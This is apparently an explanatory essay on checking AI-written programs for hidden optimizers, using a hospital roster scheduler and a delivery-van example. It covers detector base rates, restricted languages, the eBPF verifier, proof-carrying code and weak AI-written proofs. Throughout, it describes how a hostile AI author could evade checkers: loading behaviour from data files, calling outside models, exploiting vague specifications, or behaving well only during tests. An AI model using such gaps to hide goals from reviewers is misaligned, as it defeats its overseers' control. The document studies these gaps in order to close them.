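The result is much the same with real detection rates. If the detector matched the malware classifier's detection rate of 94.48% and false-alarm rate of 1%, about 1 alarm in 107 would be true. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely help, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless programs. For half of the alarms to be true, the detector would have to flag only about 1 harmless program in 10,000.

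An all-clear is more useful. The detector clears 989,902 of the million programs, and only one of those contains a hidden optimizer. A cleared program is therefore about a hundred times less likely to contain one than it was before the test. This assumes that the detector misses optimizers at random. If it always misses the kind the AI writes, an all-clear is of little use.

A false alarm about a scheduler also does less harm than one in medicine, where the same arithmetic is well known and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary surgery. The hospital can ask the AI for a simpler version or give the flagged program to a second detector. If the second detector were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, about half of the programs that both flagged would contain a hidden optimizer. But two language models that learned from similar code may well make the same mistakes, and ten answers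 from one model are even less independent.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is invented. Nobody knows the real rate, which depends heavily on who wrote the programs. If the hospital had reason to think that 1 in 10 of a particular AI's programs contained a hidden optimizer, about 92% of the same detector's alarms would be true. At that rate, the hospital would probably do better to stop using that AI than to keep checking its code.

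## Restricted kinds of program that can be checked

A hospital that can't rely on detectors can accept only programs from a restricted class, which is a set of programs that obey some rule. It picks the rule so that a tool can answer the hospital's question about every program in the class. The undecidability theorems don't rule this out, because they concern methods that must handle all programs.

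The rule that defines a restricted class of programs must itself be easy to check. "Programs without loops" is a usable class because a tool can scan the text for loops. "Programs that never send the van past the shop" is not, because no tool can always tell which programs belong to it.

### Checking ranges instead of values

Many sound checkers use abstract interpretation, a technique that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s. The checker works through the program using descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. In an example from pron, a program repeatedly halves a number if it is even and adds one if it is odd. The number can be any size, so the program has infinitely many states. A checker that records only whether the number is even or odd has four states to examine.

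Ranges are a more useful kind of description. Suppose a scheduler contains this subroutine, and the checker has to make sure that it never asks for an entry that doesn't exist:

```
def shift(day):            # a whole number from 0 to 30
    i = day
    if i > 20:
        i = i - 10
    return SHIFTS[i]       # SHIFTS has entries 0 to 20
```

1. At the start, `i` is between 0 and 30.
2. The `if` splits this range. On one branch `i` is between 21 and 30, and on the other it is between 0 and 20.
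3. Subtracting 10 turns the first range into 11 to 20.
4. At the last line, `i` is therefore between 0 and 20 on either branch. All of those entries exist, so the checker approves.

The checker covered all 31 inputs with two ranges, and 31 billion inputs would have taken no more work. Now suppose the author replaces the last line with these two:

```
    j = 20 - i
    return SHIFTS[i + j]
```

The sum of `i` and `j` is always 20, so the program is still safe. But the checker tracks only a range of 0 to 20 for each variable, and doesn't record that `j` is small when `i` is large. It therefore computes a range of 0 to 40 for the sum and rejects the program. The author can remove this false alarm by writing `SHIFTS[20]`. A checker that also tracked relations between variables would accept the original version, but it would need more computation.

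The method is sound because each range includes every value the variable can have, and possibly some others. The extra values can cause false alarms but not misses. But the false alarms are hard to predict. Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026), in *Elusive but Coverable*, prove that for any non-trivial kind of description, no algorithm can even list all and only the programs that the method analyzes without losing precision. They also note that precision depends on how the code is written.

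Yudkowsky (2008), in *Nonperson Predicates*, proposed a one-sided test of this kind for a different purpose. An AI that predicts people by simulating them in great detail might create simulations that are themselves people, and then delete them. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a test that returns 1 for every person and may return either 0 or 1 for anything else, so that a 0 proves a simulation isn't a person. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Nonperson predicate*, calls the two answers "Definitely not a person" (0) and "Don't know" (1).

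An AI could use several such tests, and a 0 from any one of them would be enough. Similarly, if the hospital accepts a program whenever at least one of its sound checkers approves it, each new checker can remove false alarms without adding misses.

Yudkowsky had no useful test for non-persons. In theory, such a test requires only enough understanding of personhood to recognize some clear non-persons, but Yudkowsky suspected that in practice people can't understand personhood only partly. Optimizers seem easier to rule out with partial understanding, because some programs plainly cannot contain one, even though researchers disagree about what counts as search.

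### Classes with no room for a search

A decision tree is the clearest case. On each run it follows a single path of yes-or-no questions to a leaf and returns that leaf's answer, so it never compares options. A tool can check whether the tree ever sends the van past the shop by going through the leaves, ignoring any that contradictory answers make unreachable. This takes time roughly proportional to the size of the tree. Comparing two trees takes time at most roughly proportional to the product of their sizes. Christiano and colleagues also found an efficient way to catch a hidden trigger in a decision tree at run time.

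However, some simple jobs need enormous trees. Suppose the van company wants to know whether the day's number of parcels for a road with 64 houses is even. Adding or removing one parcel at any house changes the answer, so every path through the tree has to include a check of every house. The tree therefore needs 2^64 leaves, while a program with a loop needs about four lines.

A finite automaton is almost as easy to check if its author writes it out as a table of states. The tool starts from the first state and marks every state the automaton can reach. According to pron, methods from the 1980s can answer much richer questions, such as whether every request eventually gets a reply, and for a question of fixed length the checking time still grows only in proportion to the number of states. However, a few lines of code can describe an automaton with far too many states to write out. An automaton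 with a state for every stage of a search could also carry out that search, but its table would be correspondingly long.

Amazon's policy language, Cedar, is a deployed example of a very restricted class. Companies use it to write rules about who may do what in their software. A hospital's rule for shift swaps might look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"swapShift", resource)
when { principal.ward == resource.ward && principal.hours < 40 };
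```

Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids something overrides one that permits it. The language has no loops or user-defined subroutines. A tool can therefore translate an old and a new set of rules into a logical formula and use a solver to check whether the new set ever permits a request that the old one refused. The solver either finds such a request or proves that there is none. This is usually quick but can be slow in the worst case. However, Cedar can only permit or refuse requests. It can't add up the hours worked on a ward or produce a roster.

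Like the lookup table B, a program with no room for a search can still carry out the results of one. Suppose an AI spends a week calculating the best move for the van in every situation, to pass the shop as often as possible without adding more than a minute to any route. It then writes the results into an automaton, which only looks up one row after another on the road. If the council closes a street, the automaton has a row for that, and the van takes another route past the shop. Anyone who watched for long enough would say that the van was trying to pass the shop, so the program shows goal-directed behavior even though it contains no optimizer.

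The reviewer is still much better off with this program than with arbitrary code, because a tool can quickly and correctly check whether the van ever passes the shop. But the reviewer has to think of checking that, and if they don't, a proof that the program never searches falsely reassures them.

### Classes that always finish

Less severe restrictions guarantee only that the program finishes. Loop-free code with a fixed number of input bits always finishes, and a tool can in principle answer any question about its outputs, although deciding whether any input makes it take a detour is NP-complete. If such a program has no subroutines, it runs each line at most once, so it would need millions of lines to compare millions of routes, and a reviewer would notice that.

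Subroutines change this, even if none of them calls itself. Here is a shortened version of an example from pron:

```
def a():       return b(True) and b(False)
def b(p):      return c(p, True) or c(p, False)
def c(p, q):   return p != q
```

We can read this as a game in which an opponent chooses *p*, a player then chooses *q*, and the player wins if the two differ. The program returns True if the player can win whatever the opponent does. Each further subroutine adds one line and one move, and doubles the number of possible games, so 30 moves give more than a billion. The program searches through moves and replies, much as a simple chess program does, but it contains no loop. As pron points out, verifying programs of this kind is PSPACE-hard. The simple checker that approves any program without loops or self-calling subroutines would approve this search, even though it is sound for halting,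 meaning that every program it approves does halt.

LOOP programs, which Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie studied in 1967, can set a variable to zero, copy it, add one to it, and repeat a block of code a number of times that is fixed when the loop begins. They always halt, but no algorithm can decide whether any two of them are equivalent. An author can write program V, which makes detours only once M has halted, as a LOOP program, and V agrees with the plain planner on every input exactly when M never halts. Equivalence is undecidable even for programs whose loops are nested only two deep.

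Total functional languages replace loops with subroutines that may call themselves only on a smaller piece of their input. They can compute some functions that grow too fast for any LOOP program, and equivalence is undecidable for them too. pron argues that such languages don't make verification any easier, and gives the example of a ten-line program in which every loop counts down to zero. Whether the program ever crashes depends on Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which was unproved when pron wrote. pron also observes that anyone can make a program total by limiting each loop to 2^100 passes. This changes nothing in practice, because no computer will ever complete that many.

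That argument is right about arbitrary questions, but it shouldn't deter a hospital from imposing the requirement. A scheduler that always finishes is better than one that might hang, and a reviewer can learn much more from a low step limit than from a high one. If every run takes at most a million steps, a tool can at least determine what the program does on any given input.

The requirement also excludes few useful programs, since most have some natural limit on their running time. A total language can't express its own interpreter, but a nurse scheduler doesn't need one. Suppose a total language could express its own interpreter, so that `run(p, x)` always returned the number that program *p* gives for input *x*. Then the program `q(p) = run(p, p) + 1` would also be total, and running it on its own text would give a number one larger than itself, which is impossible.

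But a nurse scheduler, or a route planner, does need a search, and a bounded loop is enough for that. This program tries all 3,628,800 orders of 10 stops:

```
def best_order(stops):
    best = stops
    for i in range(3628800):
        order = nth_order(stops, i)
        if distance(order) < distance(best):
            best = order
    return best
```

The subroutine `nth_order` turns a number into an order. It divides *i* by 362,880 (the number of orders of nine stops) to get the position of the first stop in the list. It then divides the remainder by 40,320 to get the position of the second stop among the nine remaining, and so on. When *i* is 1,000,000, the first two results are 2 and 6. Each of these steps finishes, so the whole program finishes, and it contains an optimizer by any reasonable definition.

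### The verifier in Linux

The best-known checker of this kind is in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Users can load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel to filter network traffic or monitor the machine. A faulty one could crash the computer or leak secrets, so the checker, called the verifier, examines each program before it runs. Slides from the Rutgers Architecture and Programming Languages Lab describe the verifier as the world's most widely used abstract interpreter.

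The verifier follows the program's paths and keeps a range for each variable, much as in the example with shifts. It rejects programs it can't prove safe, including any that might run forever or read memory they shouldn't. To limit checking time, it gives up after inspecting a million instructions across all paths, according to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*.

Loops use up that allowance quickly because the verifier checks them one pass at a time. Before version 5.3 of the kernel, it rejected every loop, but it has since accepted loops that provably end. A loop with 100 passes, 20 instructions and a few branches counts as a few thousand instructions (eBPF Docs, *Loops in BPF*). Zingerman (2026), in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, notes that nested loops can exhaust the million-instruction allowance even with modest limits on the number of passes.

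Kernel developers have therefore added ways to loop that don't require checking every pass. One is a built-in function, `bpf_loop`, which can repeat a block up to 8,388,608 times. Another is an iterator, a counter that is certain to run out. The verifier examines the body of an iterator loop until another pass would add nothing new to the ranges it tracks, and its check then covers any number of further passes.

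A single call to `bpf_loop` allows more than twice as many passes as there are ways to order 10 stops. The verifier's other rules might force an author to rearrange `best_order`, but the limit on passes is high enough for the whole search. Lowering the limit wouldn't help much, because the method that stores the best way to visit each subset of the stops needs only about 100,000 steps for 10 stops. The verifier is meant to protect the kernel's memory and keep the kernel running, so it doesn't check whether a program has an objective.

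Even the guarantee that programs finish has become weaker. If an iterator loop that runs 100,000 times is nested inside another of the same length, the inner code runs 10 billion times. The verifier can accept such a program, which can then freeze the computer. Sahu's slides for a kernel developers' conference list several built-in functions, including `bpf_loop`, that undermine the older assurance that an approved program ends almost immediately.

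The restrictions also make a lot of extra work for programmers. *Keel*, a 2026 paper on a proof checker for the kernel, traces many false alarms to ranges that don't record how variables are related, the same weakness that made our checker reject `SHIFTS[i + j]`. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects had made to satisfy the verifier. The original program was safe in every case. The developers of one program, BMC, had to split it into seven. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) describes a correct two-line program that the verifier rejects because of how the compiler translated one memory read.

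Solleza and Adam (2025) suggest designing small languages for particular jobs, so that every valid program in them passes the verifier. Anyone writing a program would then know the rules in advance instead of guessing what the verifier can check, but could express less.

A checker with a sound design can still have bugs in its code. Earlier soundness proofs for the Linux eBPF verifier assumed that its description of a variable always allows at least one value. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) deals with cases where this assumption fails, such as when a range's minimum exceeds its maximum.

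### How restrictions leak

A restriction covers only the code that the checker examines. This scheduler has no loops and could hardly be shorter:

```
def roster(nurses):
    return ask_model("Write next week's roster.", nurses)
```

If `ask_model` sends the request to an outside AI model, any optimizer runs on someone else's computer, and the checker can correctly report that these two lines contain no search. The outside model could also change while the program stays the same, so the hospital would have to forbid such calls or include the model in its review.

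eBPF has a leak of this type. Its programs can call helper functions, which are ordinary kernel code that the verifier doesn't analyze. Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) report that programs approved as safe can use these functions to violate every guarantee that the verifier is supposed to provide. In their view, developers pay for the restrictions without getting the promised safety. *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, as they titled the paper, attributes the problem partly to convenience: kernel developers added helper functions because the restricted language couldn't do enough by itself. The pressure to add exceptions would probably be similar at a hospital whose approved language was too weak.

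Reviewing a program also misses any code it loads while running. eBPF handles this better because the kernel verifies every eBPF program when it is loaded, including programs that another one will jump to. But the verifier applies its limits to each program separately, so a chain of approved programs can do more than it would accept in a single program.

The hardest loophole to close is data that the program treats as instructions. A total language can't express its own interpreter, but it can express a version that stops after a billion steps. A hospital's scheduler might include such an interpreter and a file called `ward_settings` for it to run. The checker would confirm that the interpreter always finishes, but the behavior that matters to the reviewer would be defined in the file. To prevent this, the hospital would have to review the file as code and make sure that nobody changes it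 afterward.

Neural networks are an extreme case. The code that runs a network may be a page of multiplications and additions that always finishes, while the network's behavior depends on a huge table of learned numbers. The network that learned to plan in Sokoban does a fixed amount of calculation before each move, so every restriction on loops would allow it. Researchers still needed years to find the planning inside it.

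### Building AI from proven parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025, first released in 2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues apply the idea of a restricted class to AI systems. They accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI, and propose building AI from a finite set of parts and operations that provably have the required property. If every operation preserves the property, all of the infinitely many systems that can be built this way have it.

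Checking a program's parts separately works well for halting. If two programs always halt, running one after the other always halts too, so a network with a fixed number of layers halts because each layer does. Other properties may not carry over from the parts to the whole. In pron's ten-line program, the subroutine that tests for primes is correct, but three simple lines that call it are enough to make the program's behavior depend on whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. Proofs about the parts therefore help only if somebody has also proved that the way of combining them is safe.

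Melo and colleagues also propose a filter for any model that halts:

```
def filtered(x):
    y = model(x)
    return y if judge(x, y) else approved_default(x)
```

The judge is a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a plain but acceptable answer instead. The system therefore never returns a rejected output, whatever the model contains, and nobody has to analyze the model. For rosters, the hospital could easily write a judge that checks staffing levels and rest periods.

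Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as reliable as the judge. A judge that checks only staffing and rest would approve rosters that also serve some other goal. If the model contains an optimizer with such a goal, the optimizer may also find rosters that the judge approves by mistake.

Even if a language model always finishes its reply, an agent that feeds each reply back into the model may never stop. A filter that waits for the agent's final output might then wait forever, and a filter that checks each reply separately doesn't check their combined effect. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They suggest having few enough final states, perhaps 32, for human specialists to examine each one.

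They would also subtract a growing time penalty from the agent's reward, which they say mathematically guarantees that the agent halts. The counter does guarantee halting, but the penalty gives the agent a reason to stop only if it maximizes the penalized reward, and whether it does is what is in doubt.

Melo and colleagues claim that once a system is sure to halt, its other properties become decidable. This is true for the systems they mainly discuss, whose inputs have a fixed length, because a tool could try every input. It is not true in general, and program V is a counterexample. Melo and colleagues accept that checking may be impractical even when it is possible, and suggest limiting it to around 2^80 steps. That many steps would take about 38 million years at a billion steps a second, or two weeks at 10^18 steps a second.

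### What the hospital gives up

The classes discussed here differ in how much they allow and how much a tool can find out about them:

| Class | Always finishes? | Can a tool decide whether the van ever makes a detour? | Room for a search at run time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Yes | Yes, in time proportional to the tree's size | No |
| Finite automata written out as tables | Each step does | Yes, in time proportional to the table's size | Only with a state for every stage of the search |
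| Cedar policies | Yes | Yes, for questions about what they permit; usually quick | No |
| Loop-free code, fixed input size | Yes | Yes, but NP-complete | Yes, in a very long program |
| The same with subroutines | Yes | Yes, but PSPACE-hard | Yes |
| LOOP programs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total functional programs | Yes | No | Yes |
| eBPF programs | Yes, perhaps slowly | In principle, since memory is finite, but the verifier doesn't try | Yes |

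The hospital wants a program that searches for good rosters, so the classes that exclude a search exclude the scheduler as well. It could get around this by separating the search from the objective. The hospital would use a standard solver, which many other people have examined and which no AI wrote for the occasion. The AI would supply only a list of rules and costs in a small language without loops:

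```
every shift has at least 2 nurses
no nurse works 2 shifts in a row
cost 5 for each refused request
```

The solver treats this list as instructions, so the reviewer has to read all of it. But the reviewer can learn from the list what the search is for, which is what they most need to know, and a hidden goal would have to appear in it as a rule or a cost. The approach stops working if the list has thousands of entries or if the costs come from a neural network. It also limits the hospital to objectives that the small language can express.

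Even with a short list, the AI could influence which of several tied rosters the solver finds first by choosing the order of the rules. The hospital can make this much harder by shuffling the rules before each run.

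## Programs delivered with a proof

Instead of restricting the language, the hospital could accept any program that the AI delivers with a certificate, which is a proof or other evidence that a simple checker can verify. Undecidability doesn't prevent this, because the theorems concern methods that must find the right answer for every program. Here the AI has to find the proof, and the hospital's checker only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed list of rules, a check that always finishes.

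Suppose a route program searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, and sends the van past the shop only if it finds one. An analysis tool that knew no number theory would probably get nowhere with this program. But the author could certify that the van never makes the detour by attaching a proof of the theorem in a form that a computer can check. Anthropic reports that a team of AI agents wrote such a proof in Lean in a little under two weeks. (The reviewer should still ask what the search is doing in a route planner.)

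Certificates also help with obfuscated code, because the reviewer might never find the readable original without the author's help. The author can send the original and the random choices the obfuscator made. The reviewer then reruns the obfuscator with the same choices and checks that the result is identical to the obfuscated version. If the obfuscator provably preserves behavior, anything the reviewer establishes about the original's outputs also holds for the obfuscated version.

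### Proof-carrying code

George Necula worked out the details in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). Applied to the hospital, the method goes like this:

1. The hospital publishes a safety policy. It specifies what a program may do, what the program may assume about its inputs, and which rules of logic a proof may use.
2. The AI writes the program and adds notes where the later steps need them, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop.
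3. A short tool reads through the program and writes out a logical formula, called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. The AI finds a proof of the formula and sends it with the program.
5. The hospital runs its own copy of the tool on the program it received, and checks that the proof proves exactly the resulting formula.
6. If it does, the hospital can run the program without monitoring it for violations of the policy.

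Here is a program that a sound checker rejected earlier, because the checker tracked a range for each variable but not the relation between them:

```
def shift(day):            # a whole number from 0 to 30
    i = day
    if i > 20:
        i = i - 10
    j = 20 - i
    return SHIFTS[i + j]   # SHIFTS has entries 0 to 20
```

If the policy allows a program to read only entries that exist, the verification condition has one part for each branch. For every whole number *d* from 0 to 30,

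- if *d* > 20, then 0 ≤ (*d* − 10) + (20 − (*d* − 10)) ≤ 20
- if *d* ≤ 20, then 0 ≤ *d* + (20 − *d*) ≤ 20

Both sums simplify to 20, so the proof takes a few steps of school algebra. The checker doesn't need to find the relation between `i` and `j`, because the author has stated it.

Step 5 also protects against tampering. If someone alters the program after the AI has written the proof, the hospital's tool will usually produce a different formula, and the proof will fail. If the proof still works, the altered program also satisfies the policy.

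The hospital doesn't have to trust the AI or know how it found the proof, but it does have to trust its policy, the proof checker and the tool that writes the formula. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models because a checker will reject any invalid proof they produce.

### Harmless programs without a proof

Whatever proof system the hospital chooses, some programs that never make a detour will have no proof of this in that system. Suppose instead that every such program had a proof, and that the system never proved anything false. A tool could then check all possible proofs in order of length while running the program on more and more inputs. It would eventually find either a proof or a detour, so it could decide whether any given program ever makes a detour, which is impossible. Adding axioms would cover some of the missing cases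 but never all of them.

A proof can also exist but be too long to use, and its length depends heavily on the rules of the proof system. For example, many SAT solvers have difficulty showing that 14 nurses can't cover 15 shifts if each nurse works only one. These solvers rely on a simple proof system called resolution, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proof of such facts grows exponentially with the number of nurses. The same facts have short proofs in a system with rules for counting.

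More often, the author won't find a proof, and the hospital will reject a harmless program. The rejection is not evidence that the program is dangerous. This is less of a problem than it would be if the AI were given an existing program and asked for a proof about it, because an AI that knows it must supply a proof can choose a design it can prove things about. A nurse scheduler doesn't need steps whose effects depend on unsolved mathematics.

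### What the proof should establish

The hospital would like a proof that the program contains no unwanted optimizer, but researchers have no agreed definition of an optimizer, let alone one in formal logic. It has to ask for a proof of something else. These are some candidates, with examples of what each would let through:

| What the author proves | What could still get through |
|---|---|
| The program calls nothing outside a short approved list | A search written into the program itself |
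| Every run ends within a million steps | A search through routes for 10 stops, which needs only about 100,000 steps |
| The route doesn't depend on the date | A program that makes a detour every day |
| The output is exactly what a short specification requires | A bad outcome that the specification itself requires |

A ban on outside calls prevents the program from sending messages or handing the work to an outside AI model. Its rosters could still serve a hidden goal, because people will follow them. A step limit rules out very long searches, but the program may need only a few steps to look up an answer in a table that an AI spent a week calculating.

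The third candidate limits the flow of information. Researchers call this kind of property noninterference, and for the van it can be written as

route(*parcels*, *day*₁) = route(*parcels*, *day*₂) for all *parcels*, *day*₁ and *day*₂

This would stop program V, which started making detours once the hidden program M had halted. If M does halt, V breaks the rule and has no valid proof. If M never halts, the author has to prove that or delete M. The weakness is that a program can use one piece of information as a proxy for another. A scheduler that provably ignores nurses' ages might still use their years of service, and a route program without access to the date might infer that it is December from the number of parcels.

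Exact agreement with a specification is much stronger, because it fixes every output. On the straight road, the specification could be "visit the houses in ascending order". Programs A, B and C all satisfy it, so the proof doesn't show which of them the hospital has. But the hospital has less reason to care, since a hidden search can't change the van's route. The program could still affect things the specification leaves out, such as its running time.

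Rosters are harder to specify, because thousands might tie for the lowest cost. The specification could require the alphabetically first of these, but the AI might then be unable to prove that any reasonably fast program always finds it.

The hospital could instead require a proof for each roster rather than one for the program. Many SAT solvers already output a proof when they report that a formula has no solution, and a separate, simpler program can check it. A scheduler could likewise return each roster with a proof that no cheaper one exists. The hospital would then not need to examine the scheduler's search, but it would still need to deal with ties and keep the scheduler from doing anything besides returning rosters.

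### AI-written proofs in 2026

Until recently, most of this required too much work to be practical. The microkernel seL4, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of C code and a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that this took years of expert work.

AI systems have made such proofs far easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started with fuzz tests, which run a library on many generated inputs and watch for crashes, and turned each test into a statement about every input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude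 proved 239 such statements in a few weeks. Each proof establishes that a compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^(500 million) such inputs, so testing could not have covered them all.

Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a system whose small core program checks every step. They come to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. It couldn't complete proofs for some programs, and Anthropic is publishing specifications for those too.

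In November, Google DeepMind announced proofs about the messaging app Signal. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that a system called AlphaProof Code verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. It puts the proof at over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million, written over four weeks. The proof covers a small program that uses Signal's code to set up one-to-one conversations and exchange messages. It does not cover key generation, and most of the guarantees concern attackers without quantum computers. To check that the theorems rule out real bugs, the researchers put two old ones back into test versions and obtained proofs that each violated one of the theorems.

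Those proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the security specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. That is only one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but it is still several times the length of the hospital's scheduler. A reviewer who had to read all those lines to check one program would be better off reading the program itself. The approach makes more sense when many programs share the processor description, because each new program then adds only its own specification.

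Both projects examined compiled programs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, did the same for the x86 processors found in many ordinary computers. Unlike a proof about source code, a proof about the compiled program doesn't depend on the compiler translating the code correctly, and the same method works for programs written in many languages.

Difficult mathematics is also less of an obstacle than it was. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what the Riemann hypothesis states, whereas most software, such as a nurse scheduler, has no standard statement of what it should do. For Fermat's last theorem, a tool confirmed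 that the statement the AI agents had proved matched the one already in Lean's standard mathematical library.

None of the 239 statements would show the hospital that the scheduler has no hidden goals, either. A scheduler could favor some nurses in pursuit of such a goal and still exit normally every time.

### Proofs that establish very little

If the AI writes the specification as well as the proof, the proof may be correct and almost worthless. Here is an example in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks programs against conditions written in the code:

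```
method Route(parcels: set<int>) returns (route: seq<int>)
  ensures |route| >= 0
{
  route := [];
}
```

The line that begins with `ensures` is a postcondition, which means the verifier must prove a statement about the result. This one requires the route to have at least zero stops. Every route meets that requirement, so the verifier accepts the program even though the van never leaves the depot.

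Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much is proved about AI-written Dafny programs. They rebuilt an existing system in which a language model writes Dafny programs, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, and ran it ten times on each of 164 short programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that used a definition from the accompanying specification. The latter share was nearly as low on two other sets of problems (2.7% and 2.3%).

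The verifier had still checked, for example, that the programs finish, but in most cases it had not checked that they return the right answers. Vempaty and colleagues don't blame the model, because the example in its instructions had no postcondition either. They also note that a postcondition can be meaningful without using any definition from the specification. They criticize people who report the 99.1% as if it measured correctness.

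They then tested their own system, which rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. On one set of problems it produced 1,080 fully verified programs, and 124 of them (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On another set, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Errors in the tests or in translating the programs could explain some of these failures, but specifications that require too little are an obvious possible cause. The tests also missed weak specifications. Of the 1,316 verified programs in the second set that passed the tests, only 40.7% also passed a stricter evaluation, which included checking whether the postcondition would reject wrong answers.

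A theorem can also be empty because nothing satisfies its assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus describe researchers who asked an AI to formalize the false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x* + 2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The AI made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so anything follows from that assumption, including the false claim. Similarly, a scheduler could come with a proof that it treats nurses fairly whenever a certain condition holds, but the condition might never hold.

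Asking another AI to check the specification helps only partly. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of AI-written specifications for Rust programs in which language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

Keles argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that people should name the properties proved about software instead of calling it "formally verified". In Keles's account, the proofs need no review, but the definitions, the machine model and the prover do. A mistake in any of these can undermine a claim about all inputs. A bug report, by contrast, concerns only one input that goes wrong, and anyone can check it. Experts used to examine each major verified system closely, but AI now produces far too many proofs for that.

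A verified program can also fail because of a bug in the code it relies on. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format. The fuzzing uncovered a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, supporting code that the proof didn't cover.

A hostile author that can exploit one of these gaps doesn't need to forge a proof. The hospital can close the easiest one by writing the theorem itself before the AI starts work. Proof-carrying code works this way, since the hospital's own policy and tool determine what the AI must prove. The hospital must then state its requirements in logic, which is easy for rest periods and much harder for fairness.

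### Guarantees about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach from programs to whole AI systems, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate can be a bound on the probability of harm instead of an absolute guarantee.

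Their main argument is that tests can't provide enough assurance when a failure could be catastrophic. An AI may meet situations that no tester tried, and a capable one might behave well only during tests. A proof covers every situation in the model, whatever the AI's motives. AI may also make the approach practical by helping to write the models and proofs, and the 2026 results support at least the claim about proofs.

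Andrew Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, and its guarantees extend to the world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. Dickson doesn't think we will have adequate descriptions anytime soon for the threats that worry people most. For example, proving that a new DNA sequence will not harm anyone would require a detailed model of the human body and precise data about the bodies in question, which nobody can collect. Dickson doesn't expect advanced AI to remove these difficulties soon, because they come from the complexity of the world and the limits of measurement.

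This seems right for guarantees as broad as "the AI will never cause serious harm", but it has less force against narrower ones. A laboratory could demand a proof that its DNA synthesizer makes only sequences from a list that experts have approved. The proof would require a model of the machine's software and electronics but not of the human body. If the experts were wrong about a sequence, the proof wouldn't reveal it.

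Similarly, a proof can cover which rosters the hospital's scheduler produces, but a model of how tired nurses make mistakes would be far less reliable than a model of a processor. It therefore makes sense to prove that every roster includes 11 hours of rest between shifts, and to let people decide whether 11 hours is enough.

### Explanations weaker than proofs

Large neural networks are a problem for all of these methods because a useful proof about one may be impossibly long. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, hopes that something weaker than a proof could sometimes suffice. In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), ARC's Eric Neyman expressed part of that hope as a precise conjecture. It draws on a suggestion by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

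The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. Some circuits with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits never turn an input ending in *n* zeros into an output ending in *n* zeros. A circuit of random gates is extremely unlikely to have this property. When *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too. We would expect about 1,024 such cases, and the chance of having none is around 10^(−445).

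So if a circuit has this property, it presumably has it for a reason. The circuit might flip its last bit once and otherwise leave it alone, for example, so that an input ending in 0 always produces an output ending in 1. The conjecture is that a fast checker exists which takes a circuit and a piece of advice, and meets two conditions:

1. For every circuit with the property, some advice of reasonable (polynomial) length makes the checker accept.
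2. For at least 99% of random circuits, no advice makes the checker accept.

In the example, the advice would name the last bit, and the checker would confirm from the gates that nothing else changes it. The advice doesn't have to be a proof, because the checker may accept some circuits that lack the property. If it had to reject all of those, the conjecture would imply that every circuit with the property has a short proof of that fact, which most complexity theorists doubt.

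The conjecture doesn't cover facts that are true but unsurprising. Antihydra, the small program that stops only if it produces more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones, will almost certainly run forever. But random numbers would behave the same way, so there may be no particular reason that it runs forever, and perhaps no proof that it does.

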